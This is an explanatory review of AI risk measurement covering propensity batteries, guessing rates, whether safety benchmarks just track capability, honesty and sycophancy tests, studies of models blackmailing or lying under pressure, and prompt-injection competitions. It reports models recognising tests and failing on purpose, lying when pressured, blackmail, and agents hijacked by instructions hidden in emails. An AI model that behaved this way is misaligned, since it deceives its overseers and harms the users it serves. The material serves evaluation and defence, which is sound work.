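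GPT-4o wrote the 8,376 items, setting them in high-risk contexts such as cybersecurity and financial advice. Each item has one option that serves the stated goal, one that expresses the bias, and one that is wrong for some other reason. Each item also has an intended band, the range of levels at which a system should answer correctly. For example, only systems at level 2 or above should fail a cooperativeness item with a band from −3 to 1, because they would sacrifice too much to help a partner. Every band extends to one end of the scale, so a single item can test for too much of a tendency or too little, but not both. An evaluator has to combine the two kinds of item to place a system in the middle of the scale.

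A second OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, then read each item and its rubric and assigned a band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of items, and for 83.2% their lower and upper limits each differed by at most one level.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds. Each propensity has equal numbers of items in each of six intended bands, so a rater that ignored the items and always answered "−2 to 2" would be within one level on four of the six bands, or 67% of items. GPT-5.1 did clearly better than that overall, but it scored only 54% on universalism, the value of caring about everyone's welfare. Exact matches also varied by band and by propensity. GPT-5.1 reproduced about 60% of the bands from −2 to 3 but only 8% of those from 0 to 3, because it tended to stretch short bands past zero and trim long ones. The exact-match rate was 62% for cooperativeness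 and 6% for psychopathy.

Such agreement is evidence that two language models interpret the rubrics in roughly the same way. It would be just as high if both shared a mistaken idea of what psychopathy looks like in a machine, which is quite possible since they come from the same developer and learned from much the same text. Romero and colleagues describe the result as a check of internal consistency, with no ground truth about the right band, and they don't estimate any model's propensities. To validate the battery, someone would have to show that a system's score on need for power, for example, predicts whether it acquires more access than it needs when a real task gives it the chance.

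### Guessing when the answer is unknown

One of the 28 propensities already has a large amount of data from current models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual knowledge that also records what a model does when its knowledge runs out. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and the first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The company calls the relevant measure the hallucination rate, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines it as

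Guessing rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

Correct answers don't enter the calculation, so the rate measures what a model does with the questions it fails to answer correctly.

Leading models differ very widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives guessing rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon, against 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which took second place in Artificial Analysis' overall capability index. It guessed 59% of the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol guessed 55%.

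The test also has a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. We can use it to work out how many wrong answers a model gives per 100 questions, as well as Claude Fable 5.2's guessing rate and Opus 5.5's share of correct answers. The overall scores are the latest for each model, and the top one comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

| Model | Overall index | Correct | Guessing rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
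|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 79% | about 57% | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 58% | 11% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | about 65% | 50% | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 48% | 4% | 2 |

The guessing rates don't follow the overall ranking. Carbon and Opus 5.5 are a point apart on the index, yet Opus's guessing rate is more than four times as high. The number of wrong answers a model gives depends on how many questions it can answer correctly as well as on how readily it guesses at the rest. Fable 5.2 has a slightly higher guessing rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it can answer more of the questions correctly. Carbon can answer fewer than either, but it gives the fewest wrong answers because it guesses much less readily.

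The index depends slightly on guessing, since Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the avoidance of guesses 5% of the weight. This gives Carbon an advantage of about two points over Opus 5.5. Without it, Opus would be slightly ahead, but the two rankings would still not match.

These models seem to differ because of how their developers trained them and how people run them. Both Google models rarely guess. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an earlier version of the test, OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% to 51% between one model and GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. Carbon's rate is 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort, so a profile needs to include the setting along with the figure.

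A low guessing rate can also be misleading, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. The very small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. This is another case where a tendency can be too weak as well as too strong, and the net score partly deals with it by giving a model that never answers zero. Under that score, guessing raises the expected result when the chance of being right is above 50%. The right threshold for the office assistant depends on the task, so a model that guesses ideally for a quiz could guess far too readily for accounts work. If filling in a wrong tax code costs the firm nine times as much as a right one saves, the assistant should fill in the code only when it is at least 90% sure, and otherwise ask.

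### Acted tendencies and recognised tests

The models in the February experiments showed extreme propensities because they were following instructions to do so. Testing an instrument on known extremes is a reasonable way to check it, but a model playing a reckless gambler may not behave like one that training has made reckless. The model playing a role can see from the options which choice its instruction calls for. A model made reckless by training might gamble only in situations that resemble those where gambling earned it a reward, and appear sensible on every question about lotteries.

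Models also differ much less by default than when they are instructed to act out a propensity. Without instructions, 42 of the 48 measured propensities lay between −1 and 1. An error of one level in the bands, which counts as near agreement in the October battery, is as large as most of these propensities. Random errors would largely cancel over hundreds of items, but GPT-5.1 systematically stretches short bands, and that error would not cancel.

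The prompted results are more directly useful for measuring how easily a user can change a model's behaviour. If one line about "being decisive" in the assistant's instructions can make a careful assistant careless with payments, the firm should know that before a manager adds the line.

Test recognition is harder to deal with. A model may notice that it is taking a test and behave differently as a result, and the battery's items are easy to recognize as tests. In one example from its rubrics, a surgeon urgently requests a patient's heart-rate data, and the model must either send it or let the patient die to keep the departments' systems independent. Real hospital messages rarely present such a choice. The model could behave differently without intending to deceive if it had learned to give the textbook answer to tidy multiple-choice dilemmas.

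When a model recognizes that it is being tested, this undermines measurements of propensity more than measurements of capability. A model can fail on purpose, but it can't solve a problem that is beyond it, so a high capability score is good evidence of at least that much capability. A propensity score doesn't set a similar minimum, because a model that is able to choose the cautious option can choose it throughout the test and never do so afterwards.

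Statistics on the answers are of limited help. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' person-fit statistic missed most models that were cautious on every item, and a model that recognised the whole test would look the same. Artificial Analysis found almost identical net scores on its public and private questions across 86 models (r = 0.991), which is good evidence that models haven't memorised the published questions. The comparison doesn't show how often they guess outside a quiz, because the private questions are a quiz too.

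A related worry is that a model learns to satisfy its grader. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression and doesn't show that the model recognises tests. If it is right, though, evaluators who use language models as graders would partly be measuring how well a model satisfies those graders.

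The firm can partly avoid these problems by testing the assistant during its ordinary work. Suppose that on a standard test the assistant asks for help with 95 of 100 invoices that lack a tax code. The firm could add 100 similar invoices to the regular queue over several months, with nothing to mark them as a test, and have a clerk check them before any are paid. If the assistant asks for help with only 70 of those, the firm should record 70 in the profile.

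## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety or general capability

Suppose a developer tests its office assistant's defences against fraud with 200 questions, each showing an invoice and asking whether it is forged. A more capable model will get more of them right because it reads more carefully and knows more about invoices, so the score will rise with almost every new version. The developer could advertise this as progress on safety without having done any safety work, and the test wouldn't show whether the assistant would pay an invoice it knew to be forged. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. The paper measured how closely existing safety benchmarks follow capability and found that about half do so closely.

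### One number for general capability

Ren and colleagues began with 12 capability benchmarks on subjects such as logic, common sense, school mathematics and medicine. They put the results in a benchmark matrix, a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. They then rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with more spread-out scores would not count for more.

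Principal component analysis reduces each row of this table to one number. It gives every benchmark a weight, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1, and chooses the weights that make the models' weighted totals vary as much as possible. These weights are the first principal component, and a model's weighted total is its capability score:

Capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. The large open model Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama 3 8B scored 1.10, and the tiny Qwen 1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. These scores are relative to the other models in the table, so adding models would change them. Unlike the area under a characteristic curve, they don't indicate how hard a task a model can do.

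In a group of 26 chat models, which developers had trained to follow instructions and hold conversations, the first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance. That may sound like the discovery of a single underlying ability, but it mostly restates the fact that the benchmarks agree with one another. The average correlation between two of them was 0.675, and if every pair had exactly that correlation, the first component's share would be

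(1 + 11 × 0.675) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.70

Models could do well on all 12 benchmarks because they have one general ability, or because larger models trained on more text pick up many separate skills at once. The capability score is useful for this comparison either way.

The last step is to correlate the capability scores with the results of each safety benchmark, after reversing any scale on which a higher number meant less safety. Ren and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, which for *n* models without ties is

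ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models have the same order on both lists, except that the most and least capable swap places, Σd² is 18 and ρ is −0.8. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of about 0.82. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as low.

### Which benchmarks follow capability

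The table shows most of their results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions, also used in research on supervision | 0.78 |
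| BBQ, clear questions | Answering correctly when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| RMS calibration error | Stating accurate levels of confidence | 0.20 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling a gap in the text with a stereotype | −0.37 |
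| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The benchmarks at the top mostly test what a model knows or understands. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI are both about morality, but their correlations with capability have opposite signs. A model can recognise that theft is wrong and still steal in a game. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may correlate with capability more than tests of propensity do. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlations, because equally plausible arguments predicted them poorly.

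The WMDP figures need a different reading because the benchmark is a knowledge test with the scale reversed, so a strong negative correlation with general capability is expected. The correlation does show that a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects tends to grow with its other knowledge unless someone removes it.

A developer can easily pick the wrong figure from BBQ. The ambiguous half of its questions tests for bias, and the half with clear answers serves as a check on those results. Ren and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind reported the score on the clear half as a measure of safety.

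### How accuracy gets into a calibration score

A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. The firm with the office assistant would value this, because it could then send the uncertain cases to a person. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. Applied to the chosen answer alone, it splits into two parts:

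Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. The first part is the calibration error. The second part, called refinement, shrinks as a model's accuracy rises above one half, whether or not its stated confidence is well calibrated. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the first part alone. Lower is better for all of these.

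Suppose assistant X is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time, while assistant Y is always 100% confident and is right 90% of the time. X is perfectly calibrated, so its RMS calibration error is 0, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Y has an RMS calibration error of 0.10, but its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A buyer who compared their Brier scores would wrongly conclude that Y is better calibrated.

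Ren and colleagues found the same problem in real models. Across chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for RMS calibration error, and the figures for image classifiers were almost the same. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model, since the model's accuracy stays about the same.

A more recent example comes from Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, who tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and judges which are unsafe. The official score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly passed had a correlation of only 0.16. F1 has another weakness, because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would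 get

F1 = 2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

where 0.527 is the share of records that really are unsafe. Five of the 21 models with usable answers scored below that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Scoring rules can also make less capable models look safer. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks that take several steps, and an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit for safety as one that refuses. The safest of 18 models on this measure was Llama 3.1 8B, which had the second-lowest score on GPQA. Some of its apparent safety may come from failing at harmful tasks rather than refusing them.

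### What the correlations leave open

The 2024 sample has only 26 models, and many are close relatives, such as the versions of Llama. Even if all 26 were independent, a standard approximation would give 95% confidence intervals of −0.20 to 0.55 for a correlation of 0.20, and −0.84 to −0.38 for sycophancy's −0.67. The top and bottom of the table are therefore fairly reliable for models of that period, but the order in the middle could easily be different in another sample.

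Correlations between safety scores can be misleading when few models are tested. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores, one for judging agents and one for refusing harmful tasks, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

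A low correlation with capability also doesn't make a benchmark valid, since random scores would have a correlation near zero. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for stronger evidence by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. If two benchmarks both measure bias, for example, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks had more in common with those of the same format than with those on the same subject.

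The disagreement may mean that some of the benchmarks are bad, or that "bias" and "refusal" each cover several different things. Either way, a developer can't safely use one score to summarize all of bias or refusal. Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, which agrees with the 2024 result. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias figure that companies report for new commercial models.

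An improvement on a safety benchmark can still be valuable when scores correlate highly with general capability. If a more capable assistant misreads fewer invoices, the firm using it has fewer accidents, whether the improvement came from safety work or from general capability. The correlation also uses only the order of the models, not how well each one performs. If five assistants stopped 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of frauds, in order of capability, the correlation would be perfect even though all five would be almost useless against fraud.

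The correlations don't show causation. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post by members of the *Safetywashing* team, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and so may have had more safety training. The reader also said that the negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive if developers started removing knowledge of weapons from their best models. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the choice of models, but defended them as a practical starting point.

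An experiment can partly separate the two explanations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models trained further on examples meant to induce bad behaviour with controls whose capability changed by a similar amount. Behaviours such as deception and sycophancy shifted by an average of 0.261 in the first group and −0.023 in the controls. Lost capability therefore can't explain most of the bad behaviour in these models. Because the faults were induced deliberately, the study is weaker evidence about why ordinary models differ.

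### Where research effort should go

Ren and colleagues accept that safety can improve with capability, but argue that safety researchers should devote their limited effort to problems that stay the same or get worse as models become more capable. Companies will keep improving capability in any case, so the problems that shrink as a result will do so without safety researchers' attention. The post adds that if AI research becomes largely automated, there may be only a small computing budget for safety, and it would be a mistake to use it to make models smarter.

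They call this a "bitter lesson", after an essay arguing that AI methods that make good use of growing computing power eventually overtake clever ones that don't. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that new benchmarks measure properties that correlate weakly with it. But they want safety techniques to make as many safety properties as possible improve along with capability. A high correlation can therefore be a sign that earlier safety work succeeded and every leading developer adopted it.

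This is sensible advice as long as the correlation continues and the improvement comes soon enough, but neither is certain. A property could improve steadily with capability and still be far too weak when companies start relying on it, in which case researchers would have been wrong to leave it alone. According to the post, TruthfulQA followed capability less closely among weaker models than it did later, and the correlation for sycophancy may change in the same way.

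### Honesty without accuracy

TruthfulQA is a poor test of honesty because a model can fail it through ignorance. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes, made with the intent that someone will accept it as true. By this definition, a model that sincerely repeats a mistake is inaccurate but honest.

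The test has 1,500 examples. For each one, the researchers ask the model about a fact neutrally three times, and add two related questions if the fact is yes-or-no. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Separately, the researchers give the model a prompt that pressures it to state something false. Our office assistant, for example, might say that a product contains lead when asked plainly, and then, on the sales manager's instructions, write to a customer that it doesn't. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. On a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, the results matched their labels 86.4% of the time.

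Among 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to score higher on accuracy (a correlation of 0.87) but lower on honesty (−0.60). However, the honesty score is the share of examples in which a model doesn't lie, so evasive answers and the lack of a consistent belief also count as honest. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 87%, although it made a clearly honest statement in only 14% of examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower, at 73%, despite being clearly honest in 48%.

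Ren and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the cases where a model had no belief. The negative correlation weakened, and it disappeared on a stricter measure that counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. Their published figures for individual models allow another check. Among cases where a Qwen 2.5 model was either clearly honest or clearly lying, the share of lies was 49% for the smallest version, 57% for the 7-billion-parameter version, and 68% for the largest. Within this family, larger models lied more often, and neither ignorance nor evasion explains the difference.

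A model's score on MASK might reflect its obedience. According to *MASK*, Scale Labs' public ranking page, 15% to 25% of the prompts in most categories directly ask the model to contradict what it believes, as do about half in the disinformation category. A model that follows instructions better will tell more of these lies. This is still a safety problem, since a dishonest employer could use such a model to deceive customers, but it isn't evidence that the model deceives people for its own purposes.

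Scale Labs has also tested some newer models, and the results show that a capable model can also be honest. On a private set of 500 examples, Claude Sonnet 4 had an honesty score of 95% with its reasoning mode on, while an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had 56% and OpenAI's o3-mini had 47% at its highest reasoning setting. More reasoning had no consistent effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 72% to 82% with reasoning on, but o3-mini scored about the same at every setting. Differences this large between strong models from the same year probably come mainly from how the developers trained them.

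### Sycophancy since 2024

The 2024 finding that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic has not held up as a general rule. *BrokenMath* (2025) tests whether models will "prove" false mathematical statements. Across eleven models, the correlation between mathematical performance and sycophancy was −0.68, meaning that stronger models tended to be less sycophantic. The 2024 correlation was almost the same number but had the opposite meaning, because that study scored resistance to sycophancy. Even GPT-5 still produced proofs of false statements in 28.5% of cases.

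This result probably also partly reflects capability. A model has to notice that a theorem is false before it can object, so a model that is weak at mathematics may accept it out of ignorance rather than sycophancy. A test that used only statements each model had already recognised as false, as MASK does for facts, would separate the two causes.

Studies that need less expertise show little relation between capability and safety in either direction. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) counts the points a model makes for and against a decision a user is considering. Every model tested, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, made more points for the decision than against it. The earliest models were slightly less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024 (−0.24 percentage points a year, p = 0.77). Capability rose greatly over the same period, so if it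 had a strong effect on this kind of sycophancy, developers must have offset that effect by other means.

Comparisons between two models can also mislead. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave in to false pressure in 18% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 13%. But GPT-4.1 had accepted 92.5% of statements as true before any pressure, so it had little room to give in.

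### Blackmail, manipulation and other misaligned behaviour

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) is the most direct successor to the 2024 method, which it applies to safety tests. It tested 24 models on 904 conversations designed to elicit 37 kinds of bad behaviour, such as manipulation, deception and resisting correction. A language model graded the results from 1 to 5. The first principal component accounted for 60.2% of the variance, so models that scored well on one behaviour tended to score well on the others. Among the 19 models scored on a capability index from Epoch AI, a research group, this general alignment factor had a correlation of 0.72 with capability.

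Squaring 0.72 gives 0.52, so capability statistically accounts for about half of the variation in alignment. One behaviour, self-preservation, didn't fit the general pattern, and Petrova and Burden suggest that it may conflict with the other behaviours. But its weight on the general factor was only −0.11, which is hard to distinguish from no relation with only 24 models.

Wang and colleagues got a different answer. They measured capability as the average of MMLU and GPQA, which had counted as a safety benchmark in 2024. They compared this average with success at retail customer-service tasks and with results on two safety tests. In the first test, models could blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. The second used jailbreak prompts. After their first results, they added 19 new models to the first test and 20 to the second.

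| Outcome | Correlation with capability, first 20 or 21 models | With 40 or 41 models |
|---|---|---|
| Success at customer-service tasks | 0.60 | Not measured again |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Among the 19 new models alone, the correlation for avoiding blackmail and leaks was 0.07. The uncertainty is too large for either change between the two columns to be statistically clear. Still, the early figure of −0.44 would have supported a worrying claim, for which the wider sample gives little evidence.

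The two studies' results can differ so much partly because they tested different behaviours and partly because of who made the models. In Petrova and Burden's ranking, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places, and the bottom nine were all open models. Those two companies may be spending heavily on both capability and alignment, which would help explain the high correlation. Comparisons within a single company are less consistent. Google's and Alibaba's larger or newer models usually scored higher than their smaller or older ones, but Mistral Large 3 came last, below Mistral's small and medium models.

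Wang and colleagues checked this more directly. Within companies, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for jailbreaks, and its sign varied by company. After they adjusted for capability, the company that made the model still accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the blackmail and leak results and over half in the jailbreak results. A ranking reported in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* in late 2025 fits this pattern. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first for capability but ninth for safety, while Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind it in capability and ranked first for safety.

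Capability also did not predict misbehaviour among agents doing business with each other. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), twelve leading models ran simulated vending businesses and exchanged emails. A model's profit rank when working alone did not correlate with how often its emails were misaligned, and stronger models did not single out weaker ones. With only twelve models, though, a correlation would need to be nearly 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance.

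The direction of the correlation between capability and harmful behaviour can depend on the training environment. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports on models trained with reinforcement learning in three environments where harmful behaviour could emerge. The more capable models developed less of it in one environment and more in the other two. The bootstrap confidence intervals for all three correlations excluded zero, although one of the positive correlations depended heavily on which models were in the sample. A developer who measured the correlation in only one of these environments could therefore predict the wrong sign for another.

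## Whether more capable systems resist attack better

A risk profile can describe a vulnerability, such as the office assistant's weakness to prompt injection, by what an attacker can reach, how often attacks succeed, and how bad the result is. What an attacker can reach takes the least work to assess. The firm can do it itself by listing everything the assistant reads that a stranger could have written, such as emails, supplier websites and shared files, and every tool that changes something outside the conversation.

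### Scoring how bad a flaw is

Security teams rate flaws in ordinary software with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers fixed questions, including whether an attacker can work over the internet, whether they need an account, and how badly an attack would affect the secrecy, correctness and availability of data. A published formula turns the answers into a base score from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists version 4.0 scores up to 3.9 as Low, 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High and 9.0 or above as Critical. The score measures severity, not risk, because it leaves out how likely an attack is and what a particular firm keeps on the system.

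Careful assessors can still rate the same flaw differently. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant that let an outsider extract a company's information by hiding instructions in an email. GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, lists two severity scores for it under the same version of CVSS: 9.3 (Critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (High) from NIST, the US standards agency. Microsoft counted effects beyond the flawed component and a small effect on the correctness of data, while NIST counted neither.

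CVSS also has no questions about what an agent might do with a flaw. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has proposed an extension called AIVSS, which reached version 0.8 in March 2026. It starts from the CVSS score and adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, such as acting without human approval, access to powerful tools, and long-term memory. T ranges from 0.5 for a theoretical attack to 1 for one already in use. M is 1 if the agent has no effective defences and 0.67 if it has strong ones.

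In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The attack is difficult and its direct damage is small, so the CVSS score is only 2.1, which is Low. But the assistant gets 6.5 of the 10 points for F, partly because it remembers earlier sessions and can change its own goals. With T at 0.97 and M at 1,

AIVSS = 2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 7.1

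The flaw is now rated High. Since most of the score comes from the assistant's design, OWASP recommends restricting the assistant before patching the flaw. Removing its long-term memory, for example, would lower F to 5.5 and the score to 6.3, which is rated Medium.

This formula raises nearly every score. For an agent with the same F and T, any flaw with a CVSS score of 2 or more would be High or Critical. CVSS rates three of OWASP's ten examples Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. A security team deciding what to fix first would learn less from the AIVSS ratings, especially since OWASP advises against ranking flaws within a band.

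The formula has also changed a lot between versions. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of an agent payment system, used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score with F. With the same inputs, that version would give the goal-shifting attack 4.2 instead of 7.1. A safer option is to keep the CVSS score separate from a score for agent risks, as *SkillVetBench* (2026) does for add-ons that give agents new skills. It treats a large gap between the two scores as a warning.

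All these schemes rate a flaw by what could happen. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, instead graded what hijacked agents did in 410 test runs. The scale runs from 0 (no harm) to 6 (a chain of worsening actions), with irreversible damage to the user's own files at 3, effects on other people at 4 and giving someone new access at 5. One defence removed the dangerous tools from an agent built on GPT-4o mini, and the measured attack success rate fell from 40% to 0%. But in one run the agent leaked information to an outsider through a tool the defence had left in place, and the benchmark's automatic check missed it. Another defence cut the success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at levels 5 and 6 rose from one to three. That is too few runs to show that the defence made the worst outcomes more common, but it does show why success rates should be reported with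 severity grades.

### Two public competitions

An attack on ordinary software usually works every time against an unpatched machine, but a given hostile text may work on a language model once in ten tries. Evaluators therefore need to know the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that make a system do what the attacker wants. The largest datasets come from two competitions that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with support from the UK AI Security Institute and leading developers.

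*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on the first competition, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, for $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time. Indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, succeeded 27.1% of the time. The rate for indirect attacks matters more for the office assistant, because a stranger can reach the assistant only through things like emails and invoices.

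Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt per job, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the jobs. With ten attempts, most models broke their rules in close to 100% of the jobs.

The second competition, held in late 2025, covered only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Employees of several developers of the tested models helped write the paper, but favouritism is less of a concern because participants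 didn't know which model they were attacking.

The overall attack success rates don't show that agents became safer between the competitions. Zou and colleagues divided successes by user sessions and got 12.7%, while Dziemian and colleagues divided by attempts and got about 3%. Dividing Zou and colleagues' 2025 successes by attempts also gives about 3%. The later competition also had different scenarios and a stricter definition of success.

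They also don't show how often a real assistant will fall for a fraud. Participants in the second competition could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages a real fraudster usually lacks. But a fraudster can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would need about 139 attempts for an even chance of success against Opus 4.5, and 8 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attempts aren't independent, but successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. Sending 139 emails costs almost nothing, so even the lowest rate in the competition is a reason to cap payments.

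### How much capability explains

Dziemian and colleagues compared the models' attack success rates with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. More capable models were hijacked slightly less often, with a correlation of −0.31 (p = 0.3). The squared correlation is 0.096, so capability statistically accounts for about a tenth of the variation in attack success.

With only 13 models, even this is uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.74 to 0.29, so the result is compatible with more capable models being much more resistant to attack or slightly less. A capability score therefore cannot replace a security test. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against one and 4.8% against the other.

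The relation looks clearer within one family. Among the Claude 4.5 models, the rate was 1.3% for Haiku, the least capable, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. We would expect this order if capability helps when training is otherwise similar. But three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and Haiku ran with its reasoning mode on while the other two ran with it off.

Greater capability could make an assistant either more or less resistant to attack. A more capable assistant is better at noticing that an instruction to change a bank account came from an invoice and not from its employer. It is also better at following instructions, including a fraudster's, and at carrying out several steps without a mistake. In the 2024 jailbreak tests, the more capable chat models resisted slightly less well.

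Results from the second half of 2026 don't settle whether more capable systems resist attack better. *INFUSE* (2026), published in October, tested 19 models and found that about a fifth of attacks succeeded on average. The newer GPT-5.4 resisted better than GPT-5 (12.6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 26.3%), but the small GPT-5-Nano resisted best of the three, at 8.4%. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), larger models tended to resist jailbreaks better (a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success), but with seven models the result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against Mistral's model with 7 billion parameters, about twice the rate for a Llama model less than half its size.

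Size predicts resistance even less reliably in some other settings. In *RIPA* (2026), a study of language models that control robots, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters failed against every type of attack in every run, while one with 8 billion consistently resisted one of the types. *BASIS* (2026) compared six models under standing instructions that varied in how clearly they separated the task from outside text. When the separation was weak, several of the larger models resisted attack less well than the smaller ones.

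*AgentPerturb* (2026) measured a related property, how much of its normal score an agent loses when its interactions don't go as expected. More capable models tended to lose less, but the trend was weak. On one benchmark, two DeepSeek models one point apart on a capability index differed more than tenfold in their losses. The ranking of the ten models on that benchmark was almost unrelated to their ranking on another. If robustness varies that much between environments, the firm needs a test that resembles its own inbox.

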